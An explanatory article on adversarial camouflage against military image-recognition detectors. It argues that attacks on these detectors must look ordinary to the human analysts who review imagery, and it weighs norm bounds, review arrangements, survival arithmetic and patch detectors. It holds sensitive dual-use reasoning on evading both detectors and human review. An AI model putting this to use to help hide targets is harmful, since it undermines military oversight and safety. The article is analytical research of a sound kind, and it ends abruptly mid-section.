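# Why attacks on military image recognition must look ordinary to human operators

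## What does the claim say, and what does it argue against?

Armed forces increasingly use detectors to search imagery from drones, vehicles and fixed cameras. Detectors are trained image-recognition models that mark and label objects, such as vehicles. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper given at a military communications conference, describes them as often the first stage of a chain that alerts human operators or further software. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a model make a mistake. Researchers have published thousands of papers on these attacks since 2013, and many measure an attack by how little it alters the picture. Critics argue that this is the wrong measure for military use, because where a person reviews the imagery before a strike, the attacked scene has to look ordinary to that person, and the amount of change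 matters little.

An attack on image recognition can be imperceptible or inconspicuous. In an imperceptible attack, a person cannot tell the altered picture from the original. For example, someone with access to the file of an aerial photograph could shift its pixels' colour values very slightly, so that a detector no longer finds the army lorry in it. An inconspicuous attack is visible but looks ordinary in its setting. Without touching the file, the crew could hide the lorry from the detector by repainting it in angular patches of green and brown that a computer has arranged for the purpose. Anyone can see the paint, but it resembles the paint on other army lorries and gives an observer no reason to look again.

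*VFACamou* (2026), which is about hiding people from reconnaissance drones, makes nearly the same claim as the critics. It says that patterns humans easily notice are hard to deploy, so a usable pattern has to deceive both the neural network and the human observer. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) sets the same two goals for vehicles. The claim combines two assertions, that the size of the change is irrelevant and that an attack must look innocuous. Someone might accept the first and still doubt the second, for instance on the grounds that nobody ever looks at the picture.

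### How a detector goes wrong

A detector learns from a large stock of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's own boxes and names largely agree with the human ones. Given a new picture, the detector then produces a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the software displays those that score above some threshold. (Much of the early research attacked classifiers, which are simpler: a classifier assigns one label to the whole picture and does not say where anything is.)

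In training, the program computes how to change each of the model's internal numbers to reduce its error. The attacker leaves those numbers alone and uses the same mathematics to compute how to change each part of the picture to increase the error, or to push the confidence score for "vehicle" below the threshold. The result is an adversarial pattern, which researchers call a patch when it occupies one area and is printed or painted on or near the object. An attacker who has no copy of the enemy's model can train a substitute and hope that the pattern also works against the enemy's.

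A pattern is adversarial because of its arrangement, and it need not have strange colours or shapes. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* shows this with patterns that resemble splinter camouflage. The experimenters dressed computer-rendered people in random splinter patterns and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds and outlines its targets. With one set of colours, the detector scored 0.70. After a computer rearranged the patches of those same colours to defeat the detector, the score fell to 0.26. The test was entirely digital and used people as targets, and the paper does not claim that the patterns provide physical stealth.

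A detector can miss a real object (a false negative) or report one that is not there (a false positive). Labeling an inflatable tank as a tank is a false positive. Labeling a real tank as a civilian car is both errors at once, because the detector misses the tank and reports a car that is not there. An army aims for false negatives when it wants to hide something and for false positives when it wants to waste the enemy's attention. It can expect a person to look at the false positives, because analysts usually check what the detector reports. The claim that attacks must look ordinary mostly concerns hiding.

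### The norm bound

A digital colour picture is a long list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and each of these runs from 0 to 255. Write x for the original list and x′ for the attacked one. In its simplest form the norm bound, a mathematical limit on how far an attack may change the pixels, reads

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

where i runs over every value in the picture. No single value may move by more than ε. Researchers often rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so that a limit of 8 levels becomes ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Suppose a pixel on the lorry's door is a dull olive, with red at 75, green at 83 and blue at 32. The attacker may then put red anywhere from 67 to 83, green from 75 to 91 and blue from 24 to 40. To the eye it stays the same dull olive. But a picture 224 pixels square holds 150,528 such values, the attacker can choose each of them separately, and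 many tiny shifts in well-chosen directions add up to a large shift in the model's output.

Other versions of the bound limit the sum of the squared changes or the number of pixels that change. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, write the general form as ‖A(x) − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where A(x) is the attacker's version of the picture x and p sets the distance measure. The attacker wins if the model gives a wrong answer for A(x).

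The fullest account of why researchers adopted this rule comes from a critique of it, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Researchers had discovered that a picture can look unchanged to a person and still get a different label from a neural network. This was a scientific puzzle about how the models work, and it was interesting even without an enemy. Limiting how much a picture could be changed then made results easy to score. A small enough change cannot turn a lorry into anything else, so the correct label stays the same, and laboratories could compare scores without having a person inspect thousands of attacked pictures. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, had also helped to introduce the limit. According to the critique, he and his co-workers meant it as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to other problems.

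The critics' evidence suggests that robustness within a bound did not carry over to attacks outside it. The best defence then known for a standard set of handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to break it within its bound. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, leaving the digits plainly readable, the defence failed every time.

The bound is also a crude approximation of what people see. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel makes a large numerical change in most pictures, but hardly anyone will notice it. Two altered pictures can be equally far from the original by the formula even though one looks untouched and the other ruined. Whether a person notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have any reason to search for differences, which ε does not take into account.

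A more basic objection is that the bound describes changes to a file, which a military enemy rarely has. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study sceptical of attacks meant to hide objects, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) therefore assume that the attacker must alter the object itself with paint, stickers or reflective surfaces. An intruder inside the network could alter the file, and an imperceptible change would help the intruder stay undiscovered. But Zhang and colleagues add that such an intruder could also launch more destructive attacks.

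Tiny changes are also easily lost outside the digital file. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (October 2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues reported that they could defeat a face-recognition model by shifting the pixels of a face by 1.7 levels on average. When they printed adversarial patterns and scanned them back in, the printing and scanning alone introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, more than thirteen times the size of the attack and nearly three times the 8 levels in the worked example. Such attacks can still work. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) cites a study in which digital attacks worked after being printed and photographed with a phone, but also later work that found them hard to reproduce once viewpoint and camera noise varied.

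A painter has no reason to stay within the limit of ε = 8/255. Repainting the olive door in a sand colour with a red value of 194 changes that value by 119 levels, about fifteen times the limit. By the formula, an ordinary repaint for desert service is therefore a much larger change than the invisible noise. The formula also needs an original image to subtract, and the analyst looking at the lorry has no picture of it from the same moment without its paint. Earlier imagery of the same vehicle might come close, but a new coat of paint on a vehicle is normal.

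An enemy who paints a pattern escapes the norm bound but must consider what people will make of the pattern. *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that strong physical attacks need large changes, which produced large and unrealistic distortions in the attacks it reviews. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), a survey of attacks on aerial and satellite imagery, also contrasts digital changes, which are hard to notice, with physical ones, which are hard to make unobtrusive.

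### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues replace the single bound with a scale of what an attacker may do, and ask for at least one realistic example of each kind of attack.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input so that no person can detect the change | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input in any way, provided its content survives | Pirates crop or re-film a pay-per-view boxing match to escape a copyright filter, and viewers put up with it |
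| Non-suspicious input | Present anything that looks to a person like a real input | People banned from a site disguise themselves to pass face-recognition cameras while guards patrol |
| Content-constrained input | Present anything that carries a required content | Spammers compose image advertisements that pass a mail filter |
| Unconstrained input | Present anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

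The empty cell in the first row is central to their argument. They searched for a real product or system where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and found none. They grant that subtlety can help, because a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may keep working for longer before the defender discovers it. An attacker therefore has reason to prefer a small change, but can try something else if that isn't possible.

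Under the claim about military imagery, the painted lorry counts as a non-suspicious input. In the table's example, the guards don't know what the banned people look like, but they have been told to watch for covered faces and odd behaviour, so an intruder can use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Gilmer and colleagues say that without the guards the same case becomes unconstrained, and the intruder could wear anything that defeats the camera. The military claim also depends on somebody watching.

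The comparison with the banned visitor is imperfect, because the visitor may turn up looking like anybody. A commander who wants to hide a tank cannot present just any ordinary scene, because the tank has to be in it and still be able to drive and fire. The military attacker therefore has to meet a constraint on what the scene contains as well as make it look unsuspicious.

### Where "inconspicuous" comes from

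The use of "inconspicuous" in this sense goes back at least to Sharif and colleagues, who presented inconspicuous physical attacks as a new class. They define an attack as inconspicuous if neither a person at the scene nor a person watching the camera feed should notice that an attack is taking place. This includes both changes that nobody can see and visible changes that seem natural. They argued that such attacks matter because they survive at least a cursory investigation and give the attacker a plausible excuse, since a failure to recognise someone in ordinary glasses looks like a machine's mistake.

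The researchers' example was a pair of glasses. They printed a coloured pattern on glossy paper, for about 22 cents a pair, and fixed it to real frames. To keep the frames plausible, they penalised abrupt changes of colour between neighbouring pixels. Three of the researchers then wore the frames in front of two face-recognition models, in a room without outside windows. All three escaped recognition in every picture with a model trained on 143 people, and in 100, 97 and 80 percent of pictures with a model trained on ten. The man with the 80 percent rate needed larger frames to reach it, and the researchers admit that these were more conspicuous. One male researcher passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88 percent of his pictures.

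Another experiment in the same work shows that the size of a pixel change has little to do with whether a face looks ordinary. To stop a program from finding a face at all, Sharif and colleagues first had to change its pixels by 16 levels on average, which was noticeable. After they digitally added glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses, black marks under the eyes and a winter hat, a change of 3 levels was enough. The figure was lower because it didn't include the changes made by adding these accessories.

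The study did not test whether onlookers found the glasses unremarkable. The researchers say inconspicuousness is subjective and that only studies with human subjects could measure it properly. They leave such studies for future work. A follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), claims to produce less conspicuous frames. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) uses the term "suspiciousness" instead, with the example that most people would take stickers on a stop sign for vandalism but would find a printed poster over the whole sign highly suspicious. To keep suspiciousness low in its experiments, it requires the attack to alter only a small part of the object and to resemble everyday wear or defacement, so size is again part of the test.

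### The pattern and the object

A person looking at an attacked scene may notice the odd pattern, but may also notice the tank. The word "inconspicuous" covers only the pattern. Much of the appeal of the glasses that fool face recognition comes from a setting where an inconspicuous pattern was enough, because bystanders can see the wearer's face but don't know whose face to expect. Once an observer does know, the glasses stop helping. Gilmer and colleagues make this objection about a checkpoint where a guard can compare the visitor with the picture the system returns. They argue that an attacker would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard.

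An imagery analyst is in the same position as that guard. Even if a pattern on a tank passes for ordinary paint, an analyst who examines the picture can still recognize the tank and mark it by hand.

The two kinds of noticing also harm the attacker in different ways. If the analyst sees the tank but finds nothing odd about its paint, the attacker may lose the tank, but the miss looks like one of the detector's everyday failures and the pattern can keep working elsewhere. If the analyst recognises the pattern as an attack, the attacker may lose the method, because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, defenders can often easily update a model against a particular attack once they know about it. A strange pattern can even draw attention to an object the observer would otherwise have missed. Raff and colleagues make this point about a printed sticker worn on a hat to defeat face recognition, since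 the sticker is a sign that the wearer is hiding something.

Recent work on camouflage tends to use words such as "stealthy" and "natural" without separating the two aims. *VFACamou* generates patterns meant to look natural and also to blend into the environment, which would help to hide the wearer. One of the two strategies in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* adapts a vehicle's appearance to its surroundings, which would also help to hide the vehicle. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* aims chiefly to make its patterns resemble those that armies already use, which helps them pass as ordinary. Whether they also hide the wearer from people is a separate question, which the paper leaves to future human studies. If they do not, they protect the wearer only until someone examines the picture.

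## When does a person see the attacked scene?

An attack has to look ordinary only if somebody looks at it, and armed forces put people at different points between the camera and the strike. Whether a person looks also depends on the attacker's goal. Analysts usually check a decoy that the detector reports, but nothing prompts them to look for an object it missed. To look ordinary, a decoy has to look like a real vehicle. A computed pattern on a sheet of plywood might make a detector report a tank, but a person would see that it was plywood.

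| Where people review | Does a hidden object have to look ordinary? | Does a decoy have to look real? |
|---|---|---|
| A person watches the whole feed, with cues from the detector | Yes | Yes |
| A person reviews only what the detector flags | Only to survive spot checks and keep the method secret | Yes, to draw fire; less so to waste time |
| A person picks the target and the weapon guides itself | Until launch, but not afterwards | Yes, if a person has to pick it; no, if it only has to divert the weapon in flight |
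| No person takes part | No | No |

### A person watches the whole feed

The claim fits best where an operator watches the video continuously and the detector only adds boxes to it. American special operators worked roughly this way with early versions of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing imagery with AI. A Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme mentions a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong, so the operators had good reason to keep watching the video.

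If the detector fails to draw a box around a tank, the tank still appears on the operator's screen. To stay hidden, it has to evade both the detector and the operator, and a garish pattern would make it easier for the operator to spot.

van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, reach a stricter conclusion. Because operators are in the loop, they write, an attack must be "visually imperceptible", so that the operator stays unaware of it. This follows from the kind of attack they study. They lay one faint computed pattern over every frame of a video, which in practice would require access to the camera or its output. They used a norm bound of 8/255, which they chose partly by looking at the results. In one test they computed the pattern from footage of vehicles 1,500 metres away and applied it to footage from other distances.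 The detector's score typically fell by more than 95 percent.

An overlay of this kind covers sky, ground and vehicle alike. If the operator could see it, it would look like a camera fault or tampering, so it has to be imperceptible, unlike paint on a lorry. *Hide and Seek* (2022), a study of whether people can pick out attacked images, draws a related distinction between reviewers who have the original image beside the attacked one, those who can consult other clean images from the same collection, and those who have nothing to compare. For reviewers with the original, it defines stealth as invisibility. An operator watching a live feed has no original but does know what army lorries usually look like.

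The faint overlay also leaves the tank as visible to the eye as before, so it can hide the tank only from an operator who relies on the boxes or is looking elsewhere. That may happen often, since van Lier and colleagues note that operators are few, do several jobs at once and have several camera streams to follow. An operator described as watching the whole feed may only be glancing at one screen among several.

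### A person reviews only what the detector flags

Armed forces that collect more imagery than people can watch have to let software choose what people see. Zhang and colleagues built their RAND study around an imagined near-future scenario in which the US Defense Department (Blue) is searching for a valuable asset belonging to an enemy (Red). Blue gathers camera imagery, radar imagery and intercepted communications. Its people can analyse only a small percentage of this material, so AI systems search it and another program combines their findings. People then review the positive detections, because the asset is important enough to justify the effort.

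Under this arrangement, if Red hides the asset from the detector, nobody opens the picture, so even a bright pink pattern would go unnoticed. If Red plants a decoy and the detector reports it, an analyst looks at it. The claim that an attack must look innocuous to people is therefore weak for hiding assets and strong for planting decoys.

A person may still find a hidden object in other ways. Blue may do spot checks. Radar may detect a vehicle that the cameras missed, since a printed pattern doesn't affect radar. Zhang and colleagues also suggest running several detectors on the same picture at different magnifications. A pattern that works at one scale will probably fail at another, and the detectors' disagreement can alert a person.

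A conspicuous attack can prompt a review that would not otherwise happen. Zhang and colleagues studied corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots in radar imagery and can disturb a detector's view of a vehicle. They judged the reflectors a poor way to hide anything. Simple software can find bright spots without AI, analysts know that these spots are probably man-made, and Blue might send a camera to look or pass the scene to a person.

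Real systems already direct attention in this way. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, writes in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its part of Maven directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. According to MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says* (2025), the agency's director said that AI helps to sift the millions of detections the agency gets each day (the article prints "detectors", presumably a slip). At ten seconds each, checking a million detections would take about 350 people a full eight-hour shift, so it is doubtful that a person checks every one. A decoy may then have to get past another layer of software before anyone sees it.

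Whether a decoy needs to look real also depends on its purpose. A decoy meant to draw a missile has to convince the analyst who confirms the target. But Red may only want to waste the analysts' time. Zhang and colleagues expect large numbers of false positives to overwhelm Blue's people until Blue has to ignore the AI system. Decoys used this way need to take time to dismiss. An analyst can reject a sheet of plywood in two seconds, while a good inflatable tank may require a second flight. Decoys also have a drawback for Red that hidden objects lack, because every false positive that an analyst rejects is a labelled example of the attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that Blue can train on these examples immediately.

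### A person picks the target and the weapon guides itself

Some weapons take over after a person has chosen the target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons calls them semi-autonomous, meaning that they are intended to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the directive's examples, including "fire and forget" missiles and homing munitions that lock on to their target after launch. Some drones in Ukraine also steer themselves for the last part of their flight.

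An operator may look at the scene before launch, perhaps with a detector's help, and the weapon's own image recognition may process it afterward. If the operator finds the tank, the attempt to hide it from people has failed, but a pattern on the tank may still cause the weapon to lose track of it. In the last seconds of flight, how the pattern looks to a person matters little unless the weapon sends back video and the operator can take over.

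An operator who recognises a strange pattern before launch might still choose a weapon that does not rely on image recognition, such as a shell aimed at the tank's coordinates. An ordinary-looking pattern helps the attacker even after the operator has found the tank, because it does not warn the operator to change weapons.

A decoy meant to attract a launch has to look real to the operator, but one that only has to divert a weapon already in flight can look like anything, as long as the weapon's software mistakes it for the target.

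### No person takes part

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An attacker facing such a weapon only has to deceive its software, so an adversarial pattern doesn't need to look ordinary to a person.

The definition also covers weapons with a supervisor who can override them. A supervisor is more of a problem for decoys than for hidden objects. The supervisor sees what the weapon has selected and may stop it from attacking a plywood decoy, but when the weapon passes over a hidden tank, the supervisor has to notice that it did not select the tank.

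Human review can also be missing at an earlier stage, before anyone considers a strike. Breaking Defense reported in June 2025 that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was sending out some intelligence products that no person had handled, each marked as machine-generated. Even officers who read such a product carefully will not find a tank in it that the detector missed.

American doctrine is moving in this direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised targeting guidance under which AI would start actions while people monitor them. According to the guidance, people start the actions now, and the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In July 2026, the Pentagon had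 not yet updated its directive, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticized the lack of a settled meaning for "autonomous weapons".

An attacker also cannot tell from the phrase "human in the loop" whether a person will see the attacked scene. A commander who approves every strike from a list of detections is in the loop, but may never see an image in which the detector found nothing.

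### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let q be the chance that a pattern fools the detector, s the chance that a person sees the scene anyway, and h the chance that this person then catches the hidden object. The object survives if the detector misses it and no person catches it:

survival = q(1 − s·h)

Any detection counts as a loss for the attacker, on the assumption that a reviewer confirms it.

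Suppose a conspicuous pattern fools the detector 80 percent of the time, but 90 percent of people who see the scene notice the object. Suppose also that an ordinary-looking pattern fools the detector 50 percent of the time, because the need to look plausible limits its design, but only 30 percent of viewers notice the object.

| Chance that a person sees the scene (s) | Survival with the loud pattern | Survival with the ordinary-looking pattern |
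|---|---|---|
| 1 (full review) | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.02 (spot check of 2 percent) | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0 (no review) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The ordinary-looking pattern does more than four times as well as the conspicuous one when people review every scene, but clearly worse when they spot-check only 2 percent. The two do equally well when 0.8 − 0.72s = 0.5 − 0.15s, where s is the share of scenes reviewed. This gives s = 0.30/0.57, or about 0.53.

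The break-even point depends heavily on how much the disguise reduces the attack's effectiveness. If the ordinary-looking pattern fooled the detector 75 percent of the time, it would be the better choice once people saw about one scene in ten. With no loss of effectiveness, it would be the better choice if people saw any scenes at all.

Repeated exposure has a similar effect. Say a satellite photographs a parked lorry once a day, analysts check a random 2 percent of the pictures, and a pattern that fools the detector on the first day keeps fooling it. The loud pattern's risk is only 1.8 percent a day, but it accumulates, and by the 39th day the lorry with the ordinary-looking pattern is more likely to have survived. A low rate of spot checks therefore helps loud patterns more in brief operations than on objects that stay in place.

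When a person reviews every detection, s is 1 for decoys, and a decoy succeeds with probability q(1 − h), where q is now the chance that the detector reports it and h is the chance that the reviewer recognizes it as a decoy. With the same numbers, the loud decoy succeeds 8 percent of the time and the ordinary-looking one 35 percent. Less review would not help a decoy meant to draw fire as long as a person has to approve the strike, because nobody would fire at a decoy that nobody had looked at.

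### When the detector and the reviewer fail together

The formula multiplies the chances as if they were independent. It assumes that a reviewer is as likely to catch the object in pictures that fooled the detector as in any others, and that the pattern doesn't affect who looks.

The same haze, shade or distance can defeat both the detector and the reviewer. Suppose half the pictures fool the detector, and a reviewer catches the object behind the ordinary-looking pattern in 10 percent of those and 50 percent of the rest. The reviewer's average is 30 percent, but the attacker's success depends only on the pictures that fooled the detector. Under full review, the attacker's chance is therefore 0.45, rather than the 0.35 that the average would suggest. A test that measured reviewers on all the pictures together would make the defence look better than it is.

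The detector's output can also influence the reviewer. Someone who sees no box may search less carefully, which is a form of automation bias, and experiments have measured how often reviewers miss things under such conditions. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that designers should test human review like any other security control rather than assume it is sufficient. The factors it lists include workload, time pressure, interface design and whether the operator has independent evidence. Independent evidence is hardest to get when the AI system selects what the operator sees. Even a skilled analyst who receives only cropped pictures around detections cannot catch what the detector missed.

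Dependence can also work against the attacker. A reflector that makes a patch of radar imagery glow raises s for that scene alone, and so does a pattern that makes two detectors disagree. In the worked example, the loud pattern is subject to the same 2 percent spot check as the ordinary one. If its strangeness led to more checks, its advantage would shrink and could disappear.

### Video gives the detector many chances

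A video camera gives the detector about 30 frames a second. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a pattern on a moving vehicle defeated the detector 99 percent of the time, the detector would still identify the vehicle in one frame out of a hundred, or once every 3.3 seconds. They consider this enough for a clever program to build an accurate track of the vehicle.

If a person reviews every detection, a reviewer would also see the vehicle within seconds, so s would be close to 1 even though nobody watches the feed. The 99 percent figure is also generous to the attacker, because in the RAND team's own test with a Jeep and a drone, printed patterns stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet.

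But the tracking software may discard such isolated detections. Trackers link detections from one frame to the next and ignore brief ones, because detectors make many momentary mistakes. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a study of self-driving cars, gives recommended settings for a camera running at 30 frames a second. The tracker starts a track after six consecutive frames with a detection and drops it after 60 frames without one. With these settings, single detections a hundred frames apart would never start a track, and a reviewer who sees only tracks would not see the vehicle.

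A vehicle that the software already tracks is harder to hide, because the pattern has to work in 60 frames in a row. If it works 99 percent of the time in each frame, the chance that it works in all of any given 60 frames is about 55 percent, so the software would probably soon lose the vehicle. A military tracker could use more sensitive settings, though these would cause more false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues may have had a tracker like this in mind.

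Their estimate also assumes, as they state, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses a lorry in one frame will probably miss it in the next, and detections will also tend to come in runs. A pattern with 99 percent success might hide a lorry for five minutes and then, as the road bends, expose it for three seconds, or 90 consecutive frames. The gap before detection would be much longer than 3.3 seconds, but 90 consecutive frames are plenty to start a track.

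### What happens once someone notices

Zhang and colleagues describe the defender's response as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a model of combat decisions from the American strategist John Boyd. They compare it with the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, in which each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's devices. It mattered how fast an army recognised that a device no longer worked, withdrew it and issued a new one.

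For AI systems, they estimate that developing software fixes, countermeasures and new procedures takes days to weeks. Installing a software update then takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. They give no fixed figure for the time needed to notice the attack, which depends on luck, the frequency of spot checks or statistical alerts. For example, an alert might report a sudden fall in the number of vehicles that the detector finds in a busy area.

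The RAND team tested one such fix in a simulation of radar imagery. Their detector scored 57 out of 100 for finding and naming vehicles. When they added a corner reflector to each vehicle, the score fell to 32. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors brought the score back up to 56. They conclude that an attacker can use an adversarial attack only once if the defender discovers it. That may overstate the limit on an attacker who can quickly compute a new pattern, though the attacker would still have to put the new pattern on the vehicles.

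A defender may take much longer to notice an attack than to install a fix. Hvylya's *130 Sites, 1 Billion Detections*, a second-hand summary of an extract from Manson's book, says that engineers could update Maven's code in a single day. But it may be no one's job to notice an attack. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some at an early stage. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

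An inconspicuous pattern therefore gives the attacker more time. In the example of the parked lorry, with its daily picture and 2 percent spot check, if the pattern always fools the detector, an analyst will find the lorry after 56 days on average when the pattern is loud and after 167 days when it looks ordinary. The method may stay secret for longer, since the analyst may mistake the miss for an ordinary detector failure.

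Wide use shortens the time to detection for both loud and ordinary-looking patterns. If a hundred lorries carry the same pattern and a satellite photographs each of them daily, analysts will on average catch the first lorry within a day if the pattern is loud and on the second day if it looks ordinary. Blue then needs days or weeks to prepare an update and hours to install it, and Red has to repaint a hundred lorries.

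## Do adversarial patterns give themselves away, and how is that tested?

A pattern that hides a vehicle from a detector may be so garish that it reveals the vehicle to people or other software. Researchers often mention this risk but have seldom measured it with the analysts who review military imagery. Some have trained a second model to look for the patterns, and others have shown pictures to students or machine-learning specialists. Armies test how soon soldiers notice a camouflaged target, but they developed these tests for ordinary camouflage.

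### Loud patches on aircraft

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues studied patches as an alternative to camouflage nets, which are hard to put over anything as large as an aeroplane. The team came from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and several universities. They assumed an army that reviews only what its detector flags, so the patch only has to fool the detector.

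They placed the patches digitally on aircraft in satellite pictures and scored the detector by average precision, from 0 to 100. Covering any part of an aircraft makes it harder to find, so they compared each computed patch with a patch of random noise of the same size. The small patch was a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the box around the aircraft, so it covered 1 percent of the box. The detector scored 94.0 with the small noise patch and 37.8 with the computed one. When the patches were twice as wide and twice as high, noise alone lowered the score to 52.3, and the computed pattern lowered it to 5.6. A large patch placed next to the aircraft instead of on top of it lowered the score only to 83.3.

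The patches were colourful. Adhikari and colleagues thought a less striking one would be harder for both defensive software and people to spot, so they computed another small patch with a penalty for colourfulness. The penalty used a formula based on a study in which people rated how colourful pictures looked. In their test, the duller patch worked much less well than the colourful one of the same size. But the team didn't check whether people found the duller patch harder to notice, and they had not yet tried a printed patch on a real aircraft.

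### A second model that looks for patches

Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, asked whether a defender could search for the patches themselves. He took ten older patches, some from the Dutch aircraft study and some made by another group to hide people from surveillance cameras. He overlaid them on satellite images, trained a detector to find them and tested it on another 1,029 images.

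He scored the results with F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the real objects that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The patch finder scored 0.999 out of a possible 1 when tested on the same ten patterns it had trained on. This suggests that an army that copies a published patch risks detection, but it is weak evidence about whether the detector would find a new patch.

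Van Etten therefore made 24 new patches for buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone pictures. He trained another patch finder on ten of them and tested it on all 24. The vehicle detector scored an average of 0.55 on vehicles without patches and 0.38 on vehicles with them. The patch finder scored 0.68. Since 0.68 is 24 percent higher than 0.55, Van Etten concludes that the patches were on average 24 percent more detectable than the vehicles they were supposed to hide.

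That percentage depends heavily on how weak the vehicle detector was. The drone pictures were difficult, with small objects seen from many heights and angles. Had the vehicle detector scored 0.85 without patches, the same patch finder would have been 20 percent worse by comparison. The finding that the patch finder coped with unfamiliar patches is more reliable. It averaged 0.75 on the ten patches it had trained on and 0.64 on the 14 others, or 0.73 without two outliers. However, all 24 patches came from the same program, and a rival's patches might look less familiar.

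The results for individual patches show that the attacker faces a trade-off. Opacity is how strongly a patch covers the pixels underneath, and at 100 percent it hides them completely.

| Patch | Share of the vehicle's area | Opacity | F1 for finding the vehicle | F1 for finding the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.55 | – |
| Small | 12% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Large | 30% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.86 |
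| Faint | 25% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Strong | 25% | 80% | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Opaque, coloured | 25% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Opaque, greyscale | 25% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Larger and more opaque patches fooled the vehicle detector better, but most of them were also easier to find. Van Etten reasons that finding a patch reveals the vehicle under it, so he judges each patch by the higher of two detection scores, one for the vehicle and one for the patch. By that measure, 19 of the 24 patches made the vehicle easier to find than it was without one.

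The last row of the table goes against the trend. It shows one of two greyscale patches that the patch finder almost always missed, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. A coloured patch of the same size and opacity scored 0.80. The greyscale patch in the table also did more damage to the vehicle detector than any of the other 23 patches. In the Dutch study, by contrast, the patch lost most of its effect when it lost its colour. The two studies used different detectors and targets, so neither supports a general rule that dull colours make an attack weak.

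Van Etten suspects that the patch finder missed the two because they looked so unlike the coloured patches in its training set. Colour may not be the whole explanation, since two of the ten training patches also have "gray" in their names, and the patch finder scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on four unfamiliar patches named the same way. If he is right, the defender can add greyscale patches to the training set, and the attacker will then look for something else missing from it. Van Etten leaves open how large and varied the training set would need to be.

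In all these tests, a machine looked for the patches. The patch finder was trained on a great many patched vehicles, as no analyst has been, but it had no information about what a lorry normally looks like. A person who had never heard of adversarial patterns might still wonder why a lorry has a black-and-white square on its roof. So neither the score of 0.13 nor the score of 0.87 shows whether an analyst would have noticed a patch.

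A patch finder can still prompt people to review the pictures that contain a patch. Adhikari and colleagues were already working on such a tool, which reports possible attacks for an operator to judge. Its usefulness would depend on how often it raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one clean picture in a thousand, a million pictures a day would produce about 1,000 false alerts, perhaps for a handful of real patches. Van Etten put patches on vehicles throughout his test pictures, so his scores don't show how well the software would work where patches are rare.

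### Bright spots on radar

The reflectors in the RAND study raise the same problem in radar imagery. In the simulation that lowered the detector's score from 57 to 32, Zhang and colleagues computed the radar reflection of a metal corner one foot wide and added it to the centre of each vehicle. The images were already composites of vehicles and landscapes.

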